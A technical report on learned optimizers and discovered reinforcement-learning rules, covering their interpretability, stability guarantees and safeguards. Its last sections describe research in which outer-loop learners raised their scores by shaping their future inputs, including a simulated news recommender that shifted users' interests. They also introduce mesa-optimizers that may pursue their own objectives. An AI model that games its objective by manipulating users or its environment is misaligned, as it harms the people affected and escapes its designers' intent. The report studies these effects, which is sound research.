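$$\Delta\theta^{(l)} = \lambda^{(l)}\big(\mu^{(l)}\,\hat d_{\text{SGD}}^{(l)} + (1-\mu^{(l)})\,\hat d_{\text{Adam}}^{(l)}\big).$$

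Both directions $\hat d$ have length one. A small network sets the blend $\mu$ and the step length $\lambda$ from running averages of the loss and the sizes of the weights and gradients, and from the fraction of the run completed. It has about 1/620 as many parameters as VeLO. Kristiansen and colleagues meta-trained it to adapt one image network to groups of 25 new classes in 10 to 500 steps.

Within that range, L3RS was about twice as fast, measured in steps, as the best hand-crafted rule. It was 50 per cent faster than a version of VeLO meta-trained on the same tasks, which in turn did much better than the original VeLO. L3RS kept its advantage when the researchers switched to photographs of places and to a network pretrained on such photographs, but lost it on networks with random initial weights. Beyond 1,000 steps, L3RS did about as well as Adam. The specialised VeLO got much worse in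 longer runs. L3RS may have avoided this decline because it can always fall back on Adam's direction.

Goddard and colleagues found a similar pattern in regression. Transformers trained on a small cap of tasks beat least squares, the standard general method, when they had only a few examples. With many examples the advantage disappeared, and the transformer trained on the smallest cap did worse than least squares. Knowledge of a narrow set of tasks helps most when there is little data from the current task, as at the start of a short fine-tuning run, because over a long run even a general rule has time to adapt.

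Specialisation also takes less computation, though the amount is not trivial. Meta-training L3RS took 32 GPUs four days, or about 3,100 GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of VeLO's chip-hours. If L3RS halves the length of later runs, it saves as much computation as its meta-training used once those runs would otherwise have taken 6,100 GPU-hours. At an original length of half a minute per run, that is more than 700,000 runs, so meta-training makes sense for a large fine-tuning service but not for a laboratory that adapts a few models a week.

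Goldblum and colleagues defend generality by pointing out that a few general architectures have replaced many specialised systems for vision, language and tabular data. But those architectures still learn each task from a large amount of data, while a specialised update rule is valuable because it saves training steps. Goldblum and colleagues also found that choosing among many learners by their validation results reduces accuracy only slightly, which suggests a way to limit the risk of specialising. A team could keep a specialised rule alongside Adam, try both on a few runs whenever its models change, and use the one that does better.

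## Can anyone read what a learned rule does?

Trying two update rules on a few runs shows which works better, but not why, or when the better one will fail. With a hand-crafted rule, we can work out some of this from the formula. Adam moves a parameter by $\alpha\,\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, where $\hat m_t$ is the average gradient and $\hat v_t$ is the average squared gradient. Suppose a parameter's gradient is $+1$ on three steps out of four and $-1$ on the fourth. The average is about 0.5 and the average square is 1, so Adam moves the parameter by about half of $\alpha$. If the signs split evenly, the parameter hardly moves. Kingma and Ba call $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. It typically falls near a minimum, so the steps shrink even if $\alpha$ stays fixed.

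The corrections for starting $m$ and $v$ at zero are just as easy to read. At the first step, $m_1 = 0.1\,g$ and $v_1 = 0.001\,g^2$, so Adam would move by $0.1\alpha/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about $3.2\alpha$, without the corrections, which reduce the step to exactly $\alpha$. The formula also shows that Adam becomes Adagrad when $\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2$ is very close to 1 and the step size falls as $1/\sqrt t$.

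The formula alone also implies two properties described earlier, that each step is limited to about $\alpha$ and that rescaling the gradients doesn't change the step. The second property holds for every network and dataset, provided $\epsilon$ is negligible.

### A readable rule with puzzling results

None of this explains how training behaves under a rule. Plain gradient descent is the simplest rule, and on a parabola of curvature $h$ it converges only if the step size $\alpha$ satisfies $\alpha h < 2$. A neural network's loss curves differently in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature its sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, on three architectures and with a range of step sizes, sharpness rose during training until it reached $2/\alpha$ (200 for a step size of 0.01), and then hovered at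 or just above that value.

On a parabola, a sharpness above the threshold would make the parameters swing ever more widely, but real networks keep training. The usual proofs that gradient descent lowers the loss at every step don't apply in this regime, and a parabola is no longer a valid local model of the loss. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at one value, but it still depends strongly on the step size and batch size.

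Part of the explanation is that the swings correct themselves. When they grow large, they push the network towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces these bursts with a steady pressure of the same average strength. The resulting smooth path, called the central flow, accurately predicts where gradient descent goes in the long run. *Edge Flow* (2026) offers a model that also reproduces the spikes in the loss. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent in one special regime, but still describes gradient descent in deep learning as lacking a theoretical understanding.

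Theorists have spent at least five years studying a one-line formula. They knew what to measure because the threshold $2/\alpha$ follows directly from the formula, but the formula didn't show them that networks would climb to that threshold and stay there. The effects of a learned rule are also hard to predict from its formula, and researchers have the added problem of working out what the rule is.

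### Treating an optimizer as a dynamical system

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, took on that second problem. Their optimizers were recurrent networks that received only the gradient and ran separately for each parameter $x$:

$$s_{k+1} = F(s_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top s_{k+1}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the network's memory after $k$ steps, $F$ is the learned function that updates this memory, and the learned weights $w$ turn that memory into a step. Momentum has the same form, but its memory is a single number.

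Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on each of four tasks. The tasks were linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a curved two-dimensional valley that is a standard test for optimizers), a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two crescents of points, and a digit-recognition network with 82,250 parameters. On every task the learned optimizer had a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the researchers chose the settings of each of those three from 2,500 candidates.

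Their first method was to hold the optimizer's memory fixed, feed in gradients of many sizes, and plot the resulting steps. For SGD, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, RMSProp changes its slope, and gradient clipping, which caps the effect of large gradients, flattens its ends. A learned optimizer's plot can be compared with these even if the optimizer's memory holds dozens of uninterpretable numbers.

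The other tool was to look for fixed points, states of the memory that stay put while the gradient stays constant. Near a fixed point the complicated function $F$ is almost linear, and the memory separates into independent parts, called modes, that each follow

$$v_{j,k+1} = \beta_j\, v_{j,k} + a_j\, g_k + \text{const}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is momentum with decay rate $\beta_j$. A mode with $\beta_j = 0.9$ loses a tenth of its stored value at each step, as momentum does at its usual setting.

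The optimizers for the first three tasks had learned momentum. Each one's memory settled at a single fixed point, and only one or two modes affected its steps much. The digit optimizer used several modes with different decay rates, and its memory could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points.

All four optimizers also limited or reshaped the effect of large gradients, though how much depended on the task. Linear regression rarely produced gradients large enough for this to matter. It mattered more on the Rosenbrock function, perhaps because it allows large steps along the valley floor while preventing disastrous ones on the steep walls. With the digit optimizer, increasing the gradient beyond a certain size made the step smaller. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw this again when they repeated meta-training with other random seeds, but could not say what benefit it had.

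Learning-rate schedules appeared when the optimizers were given only zeros as input. Each optimizer's memory then drifted towards its resting point, and the slope of the plot, which corresponds to the learning rate, changed along the way. In the optimizers for linear regression and digits, the slope rose and then fell, like the warm-up and decay that engineers often program by hand. The other two optimizers had no clear schedule.

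The optimizers also adapted their step sizes to the gradients, but without dividing by a running average as Adam does. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at a nonzero value, the memory of the first three optimizers moved to a fixed point that depended on that value, and these points formed an S-shaped curve. Large gradients moved the memory towards the ends of the curve, where the slope was shallow and steps were smaller relative to the gradient. Momentum with a constant learning rate needs a rate low enough for large gradients even when gradients are small, which may be part of why the learned optimizers beat it.

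In the digit network, biases got much lower learning rates than weights, and later layers got higher rates than earlier ones. The optimizer received no information about layers, so it may have used the size of their gradients to distinguish them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. They also say they isolated separate mechanisms but still lack a complete picture of how these work together.

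They came closest to a complete picture with an earlier version of the linear regression optimizer, which performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. A single mode dominated its memory. That mode's decay rate and learning rate matched the best settings for momentum, which can be derived for this task, and running the mode alone reproduced the whole optimizer almost perfectly. Those two numbers could therefore replace the network. With further meta-training, the optimizer began to beat momentum, and two numbers were no longer enough to describe it.

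### What DiscoRL's predictions capture

DiscoRL raises a different problem, because agents trained by its rules learn predictions that nobody defined. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) write in *disco rl*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, that the predictions identify upcoming events on moderate timescales, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's randomness. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) adds that they often spike shortly before such events and respond to different parts of the screen than the policy and value function do. When the researchers disturbed later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed considerably, so the rule had learned to bootstrap.

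A spike before a large reward is not surprising, since an ordinary value function also rises when a reward is near. The information about future randomness and the attention to other parts of the screen are better evidence that the predictions contain something new. But these findings are only correlations, and nobody can define what one component predicts the way $Q(s,a)$ is defined as expected return. The analysis was of Disco57, according to Luo, while the rule that others can download and use is Disco103.

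Luo tested whether the predictions matter in Disco103 by switching off their training, along with that of the auxiliary prediction $p$. In the falling-ball game *Catch* on an 8-by-8 grid, the average score in the second half of training fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect play. On a harder 16-by-16 grid, it fell from 0.96 to 0.05. The experiment doesn't show what the predictions contributed, because Disco103 takes them as input and untrained predictions may have given it noisy input.

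A prediction can also be useful without containing much information. Luo and Li report that when agents learned in teams, a learned prediction over 600 categories stayed close to uniform but still helped keep the policy from collapsing. The entropy they report is higher than the maximum possible for 600 categories, so the measurement needs checking. If the prediction was indeed nearly uniform, someone judging it by its content would wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

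### Operating on Disco103's memory

Luo's September 2026 audit of Disco103 mostly concerns the memory that the meta-network carries from one update of the agent to the next, which consists of two lists of 128 numbers each. Luo changed these numbers rather than trying to decode them, and observed the effect on learning. The rule's weights stayed fixed, and the agent otherwise kept learning as usual.

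The simplest intervention was to reset the memory to zero after every update. Luo did this in *Catch* with all rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. In separate runs, he left the memory alone but froze the running averages that the rule uses to put its inputs on a common scale. He used three versions of the game and 12 runs per condition, for a total of 1,008 training runs. The table gives the scores for the standard version, where a score of 0 is equivalent to random play.

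| Rewards multiplied by | Normal rule | Memory zeroed | Running averages frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

With a score of 0.8 as the pass mark, the normal rule passed across six orders of magnitude of reward size and the rule without memory across three, with the whole difference at the small end. Disco103 needs its memory to learn from tiny rewards, but memory alone isn't enough, because freezing the running averages also caused failure at the two smallest reward sizes.

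The difference between the two rules is more certain than the figure of six. At the smallest reward size, the normal rule only just passed, and in another batch of 12 runs on different hardware it scored 0.68, which would cut the range to five. A pass mark of 0.9 would also cut it to five. The rule without memory learned nothing at that reward size. The effect persisted when Luo changed how the agent encodes its value estimates, so it doesn't depend on that hand-crafted part of the system.

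A second intervention let the memory develop for 400 updates and then froze it. With rewards divided by 1,000, the frozen memory scored 0.67, against 0.68 for one that kept changing. On a 24-by-24 grid with ordinary rewards, the scores were 0.97 for the normal rule, 0.95 with the memory frozen and 0.79 with it zeroed. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the memory stores early on and doesn't depend on later changes to it.

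To test whether that something is specific to the reward size, Luo transplanted memories between agents. New agents with rewards divided by 1,000 received the memory of a donor that had trained for 400 updates, with rewards either divided or multiplied by 1,000. Some agents could revise the transplanted memory as they learned. For the others, Luo restored it to its original state after every update.

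| Source of the memory | Free to change | Restored every time |
|---|---|---|
| Donor with the same tiny rewards | 0.897 | 0.933 |
| Donor with huge rewards | 0.531 | 0.017 |
| Random numbers | 0.684 | 0.445 |

When the agent could not revise its memory, one from the wrong reward size was far worse than random numbers. So the memory's content matters, and part of it depends on the size of the rewards. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, every version scored above 0.99, consistent with the earlier result that the agent needs the memory only when rewards are tiny.

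We know that the memory as a whole matters and roughly when it matters, but not how the rule uses it. About 99 per cent of the variation among the final memories was between reward sizes rather than between runs at the same size, which fits the idea that the memory simply records the reward scale. But when Luo altered the memory along particular directions to find which ones carried the useful information, none of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect.

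### Memory inside the rule and outside it

The replay buffer holds another record of the past. As described earlier, Disco103's apparent lead over DQN after Luo reversed the controls in *Catch* came from DQN's larger buffer. Luo also ran a version that moved the reward instead. The table shows Disco103's average lead over DQN after each change.

| Change | DQN keeps 100,000 transitions | Equal buffers (28,672) | DQN's buffer emptied at the change |
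|---|---|---|---|
| Controls reversed | +0.516 | −0.090 | −0.315 |
| Reward moved | +0.484 | +0.070 | −0.090 |

The large buffer also accounts for most of Disco103's lead when the reward moved, though in that case Disco103 stayed slightly ahead even with equal buffers. Emptying the buffer at the right moment requires knowing that the world has changed, and a real learner may not know that.

Freezing Disco103's memory before the controls changed made almost no difference, with an average score of 0.55 afterwards against 0.56 without freezing. Using its memory to detect the change therefore does not explain how well the rule adapts in this game.

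### How far results from small games reach

*Catch* allows hundreds of short runs, and most agents master it, so a failure after an intervention is easy to interpret. Results differed in other games. In a miniature *Breakout*, Disco103 tolerated rewards from 0.01 to 100 times the normal size whether or not Luo zeroed its memory. In a miniature *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road, zeroing the memory almost stopped learning even at the normal reward size, and the agent earned about a ninetieth of the usual reward per step. With its memory intact, the rule still failed there when rewards were a tenth of the normal size or smaller. Even in *Catch*, longer episodes shrank the range of reward sizes the rule tolerated from six orders of magnitude to three. With the memory zeroed, the range in these longer episodes was two orders of magnitude.

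Luo also tried full-size Atari *Pong*, but none of 30 agents learned to play. In a check after a million steps, the first layer of the network did not respond to any of 18 test images. This failure is not evidence about the memory, since an agent that can't play has no skill to lose, but it means that the audit has not yet covered the kind of game for which DeepMind built the rule. The findings also did not fully carry over to OPEN, a learned optimizer with its own recurrent memory, where zeroing that memory had a clear effect in only one of six comparisons.

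### Description and derivation

Rescaling the gradients doesn't change Adam's updates, and because this follows from the formula, nobody has to check it on the next network. Disco103's tolerance of rescaled rewards, by contrast, was only observed in certain games, and it did not hold in *Freeway*. More audits would make such generalizations more reliable, but they would still not show how the rule behaves in a game nobody has tried.

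Interventions are still better than descriptions alone. Luo's experiments ruled out a plausible account of how Disco103 adapts, which observing its memory could not have done. Maheswaranathan and colleagues went further with the optimizer that had learned momentum. They extracted a rule simple enough to replace the original, so what is known about momentum also applies to that optimizer. However, they could extract such a rule only while the optimizer was no better than momentum.

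Very small networks are easier to read in some ways. The 39-input network that Moudgil and colleagues describe has only eight hidden units and no hidden memory to decode, since its only record of the past is a set of running averages that people defined. If the hidden units are ReLUs, each is either on or off, so there are at most 256 combinations, and within each one the direction of the update is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. The entire rule would fit in a short booklet, which is hardly possible for Disco103, with its 754,778 parameters.

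A reader could use such a booklet to work out the next step for any set of inputs, but not where a thousand steps lead, because every step changes the network being trained and so changes the next gradient. Gradient descent already has this difficulty at the edge of stability, even though it has one formula rather than 256. The 39-input network diverged on wide layers even though anyone with the file could inspect all its weights, and the µP correction that helped didn't require knowing what the individual weights do.

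## Can a learned rule's behaviour be predicted or bounded?

A proof of what a rule will do would be more useful than a list of its weights. Such a proof takes only a few lines for plain gradient descent.

### The descent guarantee

Write $f$ for the loss and suppose that its curvature never exceeds $L$ in any direction. Any change $\Delta$ to the parameters $x$ then satisfies

$$f(x+\Delta) \le f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \Delta + \frac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

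The middle term is the change in loss on a perfectly straight slope, and the last term is the most that curvature can add. Gradient descent sets $\Delta = -\alpha\nabla f(x)$, which gives

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \alpha\Big(1-\frac{\alpha L}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla f(x_t)\rVert^2 .$$

If $\alpha$ is below $2/L$, the bracket is positive and the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. For the parabolas in the first section, this condition is $\alpha h < 2$.

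The inequality also limits how long the gradient can stay large. With $\alpha = 1/L$, each step lowers the loss by at least $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2/2L$, and the total drop cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. If that gap is 2 and $L = 100$, the gradient's norm must fall to 0.2 or less within the first 10,000 steps.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks for neural networks. It requires the full gradient rather than one from a small batch, and nobody knows $L$ for a large network. When a network is trained by gradient descent, the curvature of its loss also tends to rise until it reaches $2/\alpha$, at which point the guarantee no longer holds. But the guarantee's conditions are explicit, so a user can at least tell when it does not apply.

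A neural update rule has no comparable guarantee, because $\Delta$ can be anything the network outputs. The first inequality ensures descent only if $\Delta$ points downhill ($\nabla f^\top\Delta < 0$) and $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 < \frac{2}{L}\,\lvert\nabla f^\top\Delta\rvert$. Meta-training makes both conditions likely to hold on the training tasks, but nothing in the network's design enforces them on unfamiliar inputs.

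### Adam's counterexample

Hand-crafted rules can lack a guarantee too. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a simple problem on which Adam moves to the worst possible point. The only parameter, $x$, must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The loss is $Cx$ on every third step and $-x$ on the other two, with $C > 2$. Over three steps the losses add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best choice is $x = -1$, but Adam moves to $x = 1$.

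The table shows one cycle for $C = 3$ after Adam's running average has settled, with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2) = 0.1$. Moves are in units of the step size.

| Step in the cycle | Gradient | $\sqrt{v_t}$ | Adam's move | SGD's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Total | | | +0.68 | −1 |

Adam divides the one informative gradient by a large number, and that gradient's influence then decays quickly, so the two small gradients outweigh it. Adam therefore drifts to $x = +1$, while SGD moves in the correct direction.

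These settings are far from the usual ones, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that such a problem exists whenever $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. With those defaults, their construction needs a rare gradient roughly a thousand times as large as the others. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removes both restrictions. For every choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, Adam fails on slopes of $2+\delta$, $-1$ and $-1$ if $\delta$ is small enough. AdamW and Muon fail on the same example, and Adam also fails when the slopes come in random order.

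At Adam's default settings, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas predict failure on this example only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, and the wrong answer's loss is then less than 0.00004 per step higher than the right one's. A large excess loss at these settings requires rare, very large gradients, as in the older construction. Heilman and Mohanty also cite work showing that Adam can converge if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are chosen after the problem is fixed.

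Kingma and Ba published a proof that Adam converges. Reddi and colleagues found that the proof wrongly assumes that the effective step size, $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, never grows. It can grow whenever $v_t$ shrinks. Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far. In the example above, all three gradients then have the same divisor and $x$ moves towards $-1$. AMSGrad has a convergence proof for convex problems, yet most people still use Adam. Other researchers could find the faulty step and fix it in one line because Adam's formula is readable, although that readability did not prevent the error.

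### Adding a known descent term

One way to restore some assurance is to add a hand-crafted step to the learned one. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analysed this on a quadratic loss with curvature matrix $H$ and a minimum that jumps randomly at each step. The learned part is a matrix $P$ that multiplies the gradient, and the known part is gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

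$$x_{t+1} = x_t - (\alpha I + P)\,\nabla f_t(x_t).$$

Each step multiplies $x$ by $A = I - (\alpha I + P)H$ and adds noise. If any eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds one in size, the parameters diverge. Harrison and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if all eigenvalues of $P$ lie between

$$-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the largest curvature. The proof assumes that $P$ has real eigenvalues and can be diagonalised.

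Suppose the largest curvature is 4. Without the known term, the eigenvalues of $P$ must lie between 0 and 0.5, so if the learned part is even slightly negative in some direction, the update increases the loss along that direction. Adding the known term with $\alpha = 0.2$ shifts the safe range to between $-0.2$ and 0.3. Zero is now well inside the range, so an untrained network, whose outputs scatter around zero, starts out stable. This also helps the outer loop, because unstable inner loops produce exploding meta-gradients. In one test on a quadratic, a good $\alpha$ gave nearly optimal results in under 1,000 meta-training steps, while poor values needed up to a hundred times as many or failed altogether.

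Harrison and colleagues then applied these ideas to the 39-input design with four units per layer. Their optimizer, STAR, adds a step based on Adam and momentum, and the network controls the size of that step. STAR also divides the learned output by a running measure of gradient size, and meta-training uses heavy weight decay to keep the learned part small. The changes add only six parameters to the original 197 and almost no computation.

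Meta-training used a single task, which was to train a small network for 2,000 steps to classify pictures of clothing. STAR stayed stable in runs almost a hundred times as long and trained a Transformer with 175 times as many parameters. The original design diverged on all four unfamiliar tasks that the main paper shows. With the right amount of weight decay in meta-training, STAR performed about as well as a tuned Adam. A user would have to know which amount suits a new task, so some tuning remains.

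The theorem does not cover STAR. It applies to a fixed matrix on a quadratic, whereas STAR's network responds to each new input and can still outweigh the added step. Harrison and colleagues also note that neural networks tend to reach the upper limit on curvature, where making the added step larger reduces stability. The evidence that STAR stays stable over long runs is therefore experimental, although theory inspired the design.

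Other researchers restrict the rule enough to prove guarantees about it. *Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) characterises the algorithms that converge linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) learns settings such as step sizes and computes the worst result they can produce within a fixed number of steps. To keep that computation manageable, it holds some settings constant throughout the run. Both approaches give up much of the freedom of a neural network. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) instead trains a separate network for each iteration and analyses how they converge in combination.

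### Falling back to a proven step

Safeguarding leaves the learned rule unrestricted and tests its proposals. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, pair it with a fallback rule that has a convergence proof. Let $T(x)$ be the point that one fallback step reaches from $x$. The method accepts the learned rule's proposal $y$ if

$$\lVert y - T(y)\rVert \le a\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 \le a < 1,$$

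and otherwise takes a fallback step from the current point. If the fallback is gradient descent with step size $s < 2/L$, the left side is $s\lVert\nabla f(y)\rVert$. The test then asks whether the gradient at the proposed point is small compared with a reference value $\mu_k$. One version multiplies $\mu_k$ by a constant below one after each success, so the test becomes stricter as training proceeds.

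The proof has two cases. If the method accepts infinitely many proposals, $\mu_k$ shrinks to zero, which forces the gradient to zero too. If it accepts only finitely many, the fallback runs alone from some point on, and its own convergence proof applies. In both cases the parameters approach a solution, however bad the learned rule is. The proof assumes the problem is convex and doesn't guarantee any speed of convergence.

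Heaton and colleagues tested a safeguard on a learned method for recovering signals with few nonzero entries from noisy measurements. They trained the method on signals with about 10 per cent nonzero entries, then tried it on signals with about 20 per cent and larger values. It diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, and the safeguard intervened only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) proposes a simpler test for neural networks. The learned optimizer and SGD each take ten steps from the same point, and the method keeps whichever result has the lower average loss on ten fresh batches. The test uses ten steps rather than one because learned optimizers often raise the loss before lowering it. The convergence proof again assumes a convex loss whose curvature stays above some positive minimum.

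Vítků and colleagues used the LSTM design of Andrychowicz and colleagues, meta-trained on runs of 100 steps. Without a safeguard, the LSTM learned faster than SGD at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. With their safeguard, it kept the fast start and then switched to SGD. The safeguard of Heaton and colleagues also prevented divergence in this test, but it lost much of the early advantage.

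For each step it keeps, the simpler guard requires about two gradients and two loss evaluations, while plain SGD needs one gradient. If a gradient takes three times as much computation as a loss evaluation, the guard takes about 2.7 times as much computation as SGD, though the two optimizers can run in parallel. On an unfamiliar dataset, the guarded optimizer still started diverging after 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspect that by then the differences in loss were smaller than the noise from using only ten batches, so the test often chose the wrong update.

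Both methods are limited by their fallback, which must have a convergence proof. This rules out standard Adam, so a guarded rule may fall back on a slower method than the one it was meant to replace.

Two recent designs address the computation required and the dependence on convexity. *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026) uses small networks only when the classical method restarts, stalls or fails to find a step. It trains them during the run on values that the classical method produced, so they need no extra gradients. Before a network's proposal is accepted, the method checks that the network's inputs resemble those seen in training, then applies a set of fixed tests to the proposal.

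*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) undoes any update after which a monitored quantity $y$ rises too far above its running average. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ per step, it proves that

$$y(\theta_t) \le y(\theta_0) + t\,\varepsilon$$

for any optimizer and any loss. This requires no convexity, but the limit loosens with every step. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it would permit a rise of 100 over 100,000 steps. It also allows training to make no progress at all.

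### Bounds that hold for most tasks

Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, object that safeguards make a learned rule perform much like a hand-crafted one. Their alternative is to observe the learned rule on a random sample of tasks. If it rarely fails on those, it should rarely fail on others from the same source.

PAC-Bayes bounds make this precise (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a probability distribution $\rho$ over meta-parameters, and they compare it with a distribution $\pi$ chosen before seeing the tasks. Let $\hat p$ be the average failure rate on $N$ training tasks and $p$ the probability of failure on a new one. In a simple case of the bound that Sucker and Ochs use, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

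$$p \le \frac{1-e^{-u}}{1-e^{-1}}, \qquad u = \hat p + \frac{D(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi) + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}.$$

$D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the bound is looser for rules that meta-training has moved far from where they started. With 1,000 tasks, a failure rate of 2 per cent, a divergence of 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 4.4 per cent, which is much tighter than Baxter's.

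An earlier paper, *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms* (Sucker and Ochs, 2022), applied such bounds to the step size and momentum of a standard method. In classical theory, a rule is designed for the worst problem in a class, however rare. Designing for the average case allows larger steps, with a small risk that the rule fails to converge. Sucker and Ochs let the user set the required probability of convergence, and a lower requirement allows a faster rule.

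Nobody can observe convergence directly, because it concerns what happens after infinitely many steps. The 2024 paper therefore measures how often runs satisfy other conditions that together imply convergence, then bounds the probability that a run on a new task satisfies them. Sucker and Ochs tested this on quadratic problems and on training a neural network. In both, a rule based on a neural network beat the baseline and converged with high probability to a critical point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not necessarily low.

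Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, stress that these bounds are relative. The bounds limit how much worse a rule does on new tasks than on training tasks, so they are useful only if meta-training produces a good rule. A rule that fails on 40 per cent of its training tasks gets a valid but useless bound.

Two later papers use this kind of statistical guarantee. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) tests its learned method on 1,000 further problems and derives a range that should contain the performance on at least 95 per cent of new ones. It reports a probability of 0.9996 that all its bounds hold, but 151 tolerances with an error of 0.00001 on each side, the figures it uses, give about 0.997. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) minimises the bound itself during training, using 500 small problems from a safety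 filter, a component that corrects unsafe control commands.

*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) applies the approach to hand-crafted rules as well, which is possible because such bounds depend mainly on test results and don't require understanding how the rule works. But they share the main weakness of Baxter's guarantee, which is that new tasks must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

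### What the outer loop rewards

These guarantees concern whether a rule lowers a given loss and don't restrict how it does so. In reinforcement learning, and wherever predictions influence people, a system can improve its score by changing the situation it will face later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that adding an outer loop can make learners do this even when the inner loop optimises only immediate performance.

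Their main test is a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table gives the reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but reduces the reward on the next step by 1. The inner loop used a simple policy-gradient method with a discount factor of zero, so it counted only the current reward and should have learned to defect. Without meta-learning, it almost always learned to defect.

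Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes everyone's learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reason is easy to work out. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ on every step earns on average

$$p - \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12 = \frac{p-1}{2},$$

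which rises with $p$. The inner loop compares two actions after the same past, and defecting wins. The outer loop compares whole agents, and those that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, so they score higher. This explains why cooperation appeared even when the outer loop intervened after every single step.

In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers with a mean of zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to its expected squared error but made the other number perfectly predictable on the next step. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not make this trade, while large populations trained with an outer loop often did.

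The third experiment simulated a news recommender. By design, showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. Learners with the outer loop became accurate faster, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, they caused more change than equally accurate learners without the outer loop, while at lower accuracies they caused less.

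A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. In both simple tests, this brought the results close to those obtained without an outer loop, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well for the recommender.

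Meta-learning was not the only cause of such behaviour. Q-learning, a relative of DQN, also counted only the current reward and had no outer loop, yet it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Unlike the learned rules in this report, population-based training copies the agents' parameters directly and adjusts only the learning rate in the update rule. An outer loop that can influence agents only through an update rule may be less able to favour such strategies. They are not possible for a learned optimizer that trains on a fixed dataset, since its updates cannot change the data, but they are possible for a discovered RL rule, because its agents' actions determine what they experience next.

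### Could a trained system have its own objective?

Training may also produce what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs a search. Training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally runs no search. A network that does search is a second optimizer, and the safety properties of the learning algorithm that trained it may not carry over to it.

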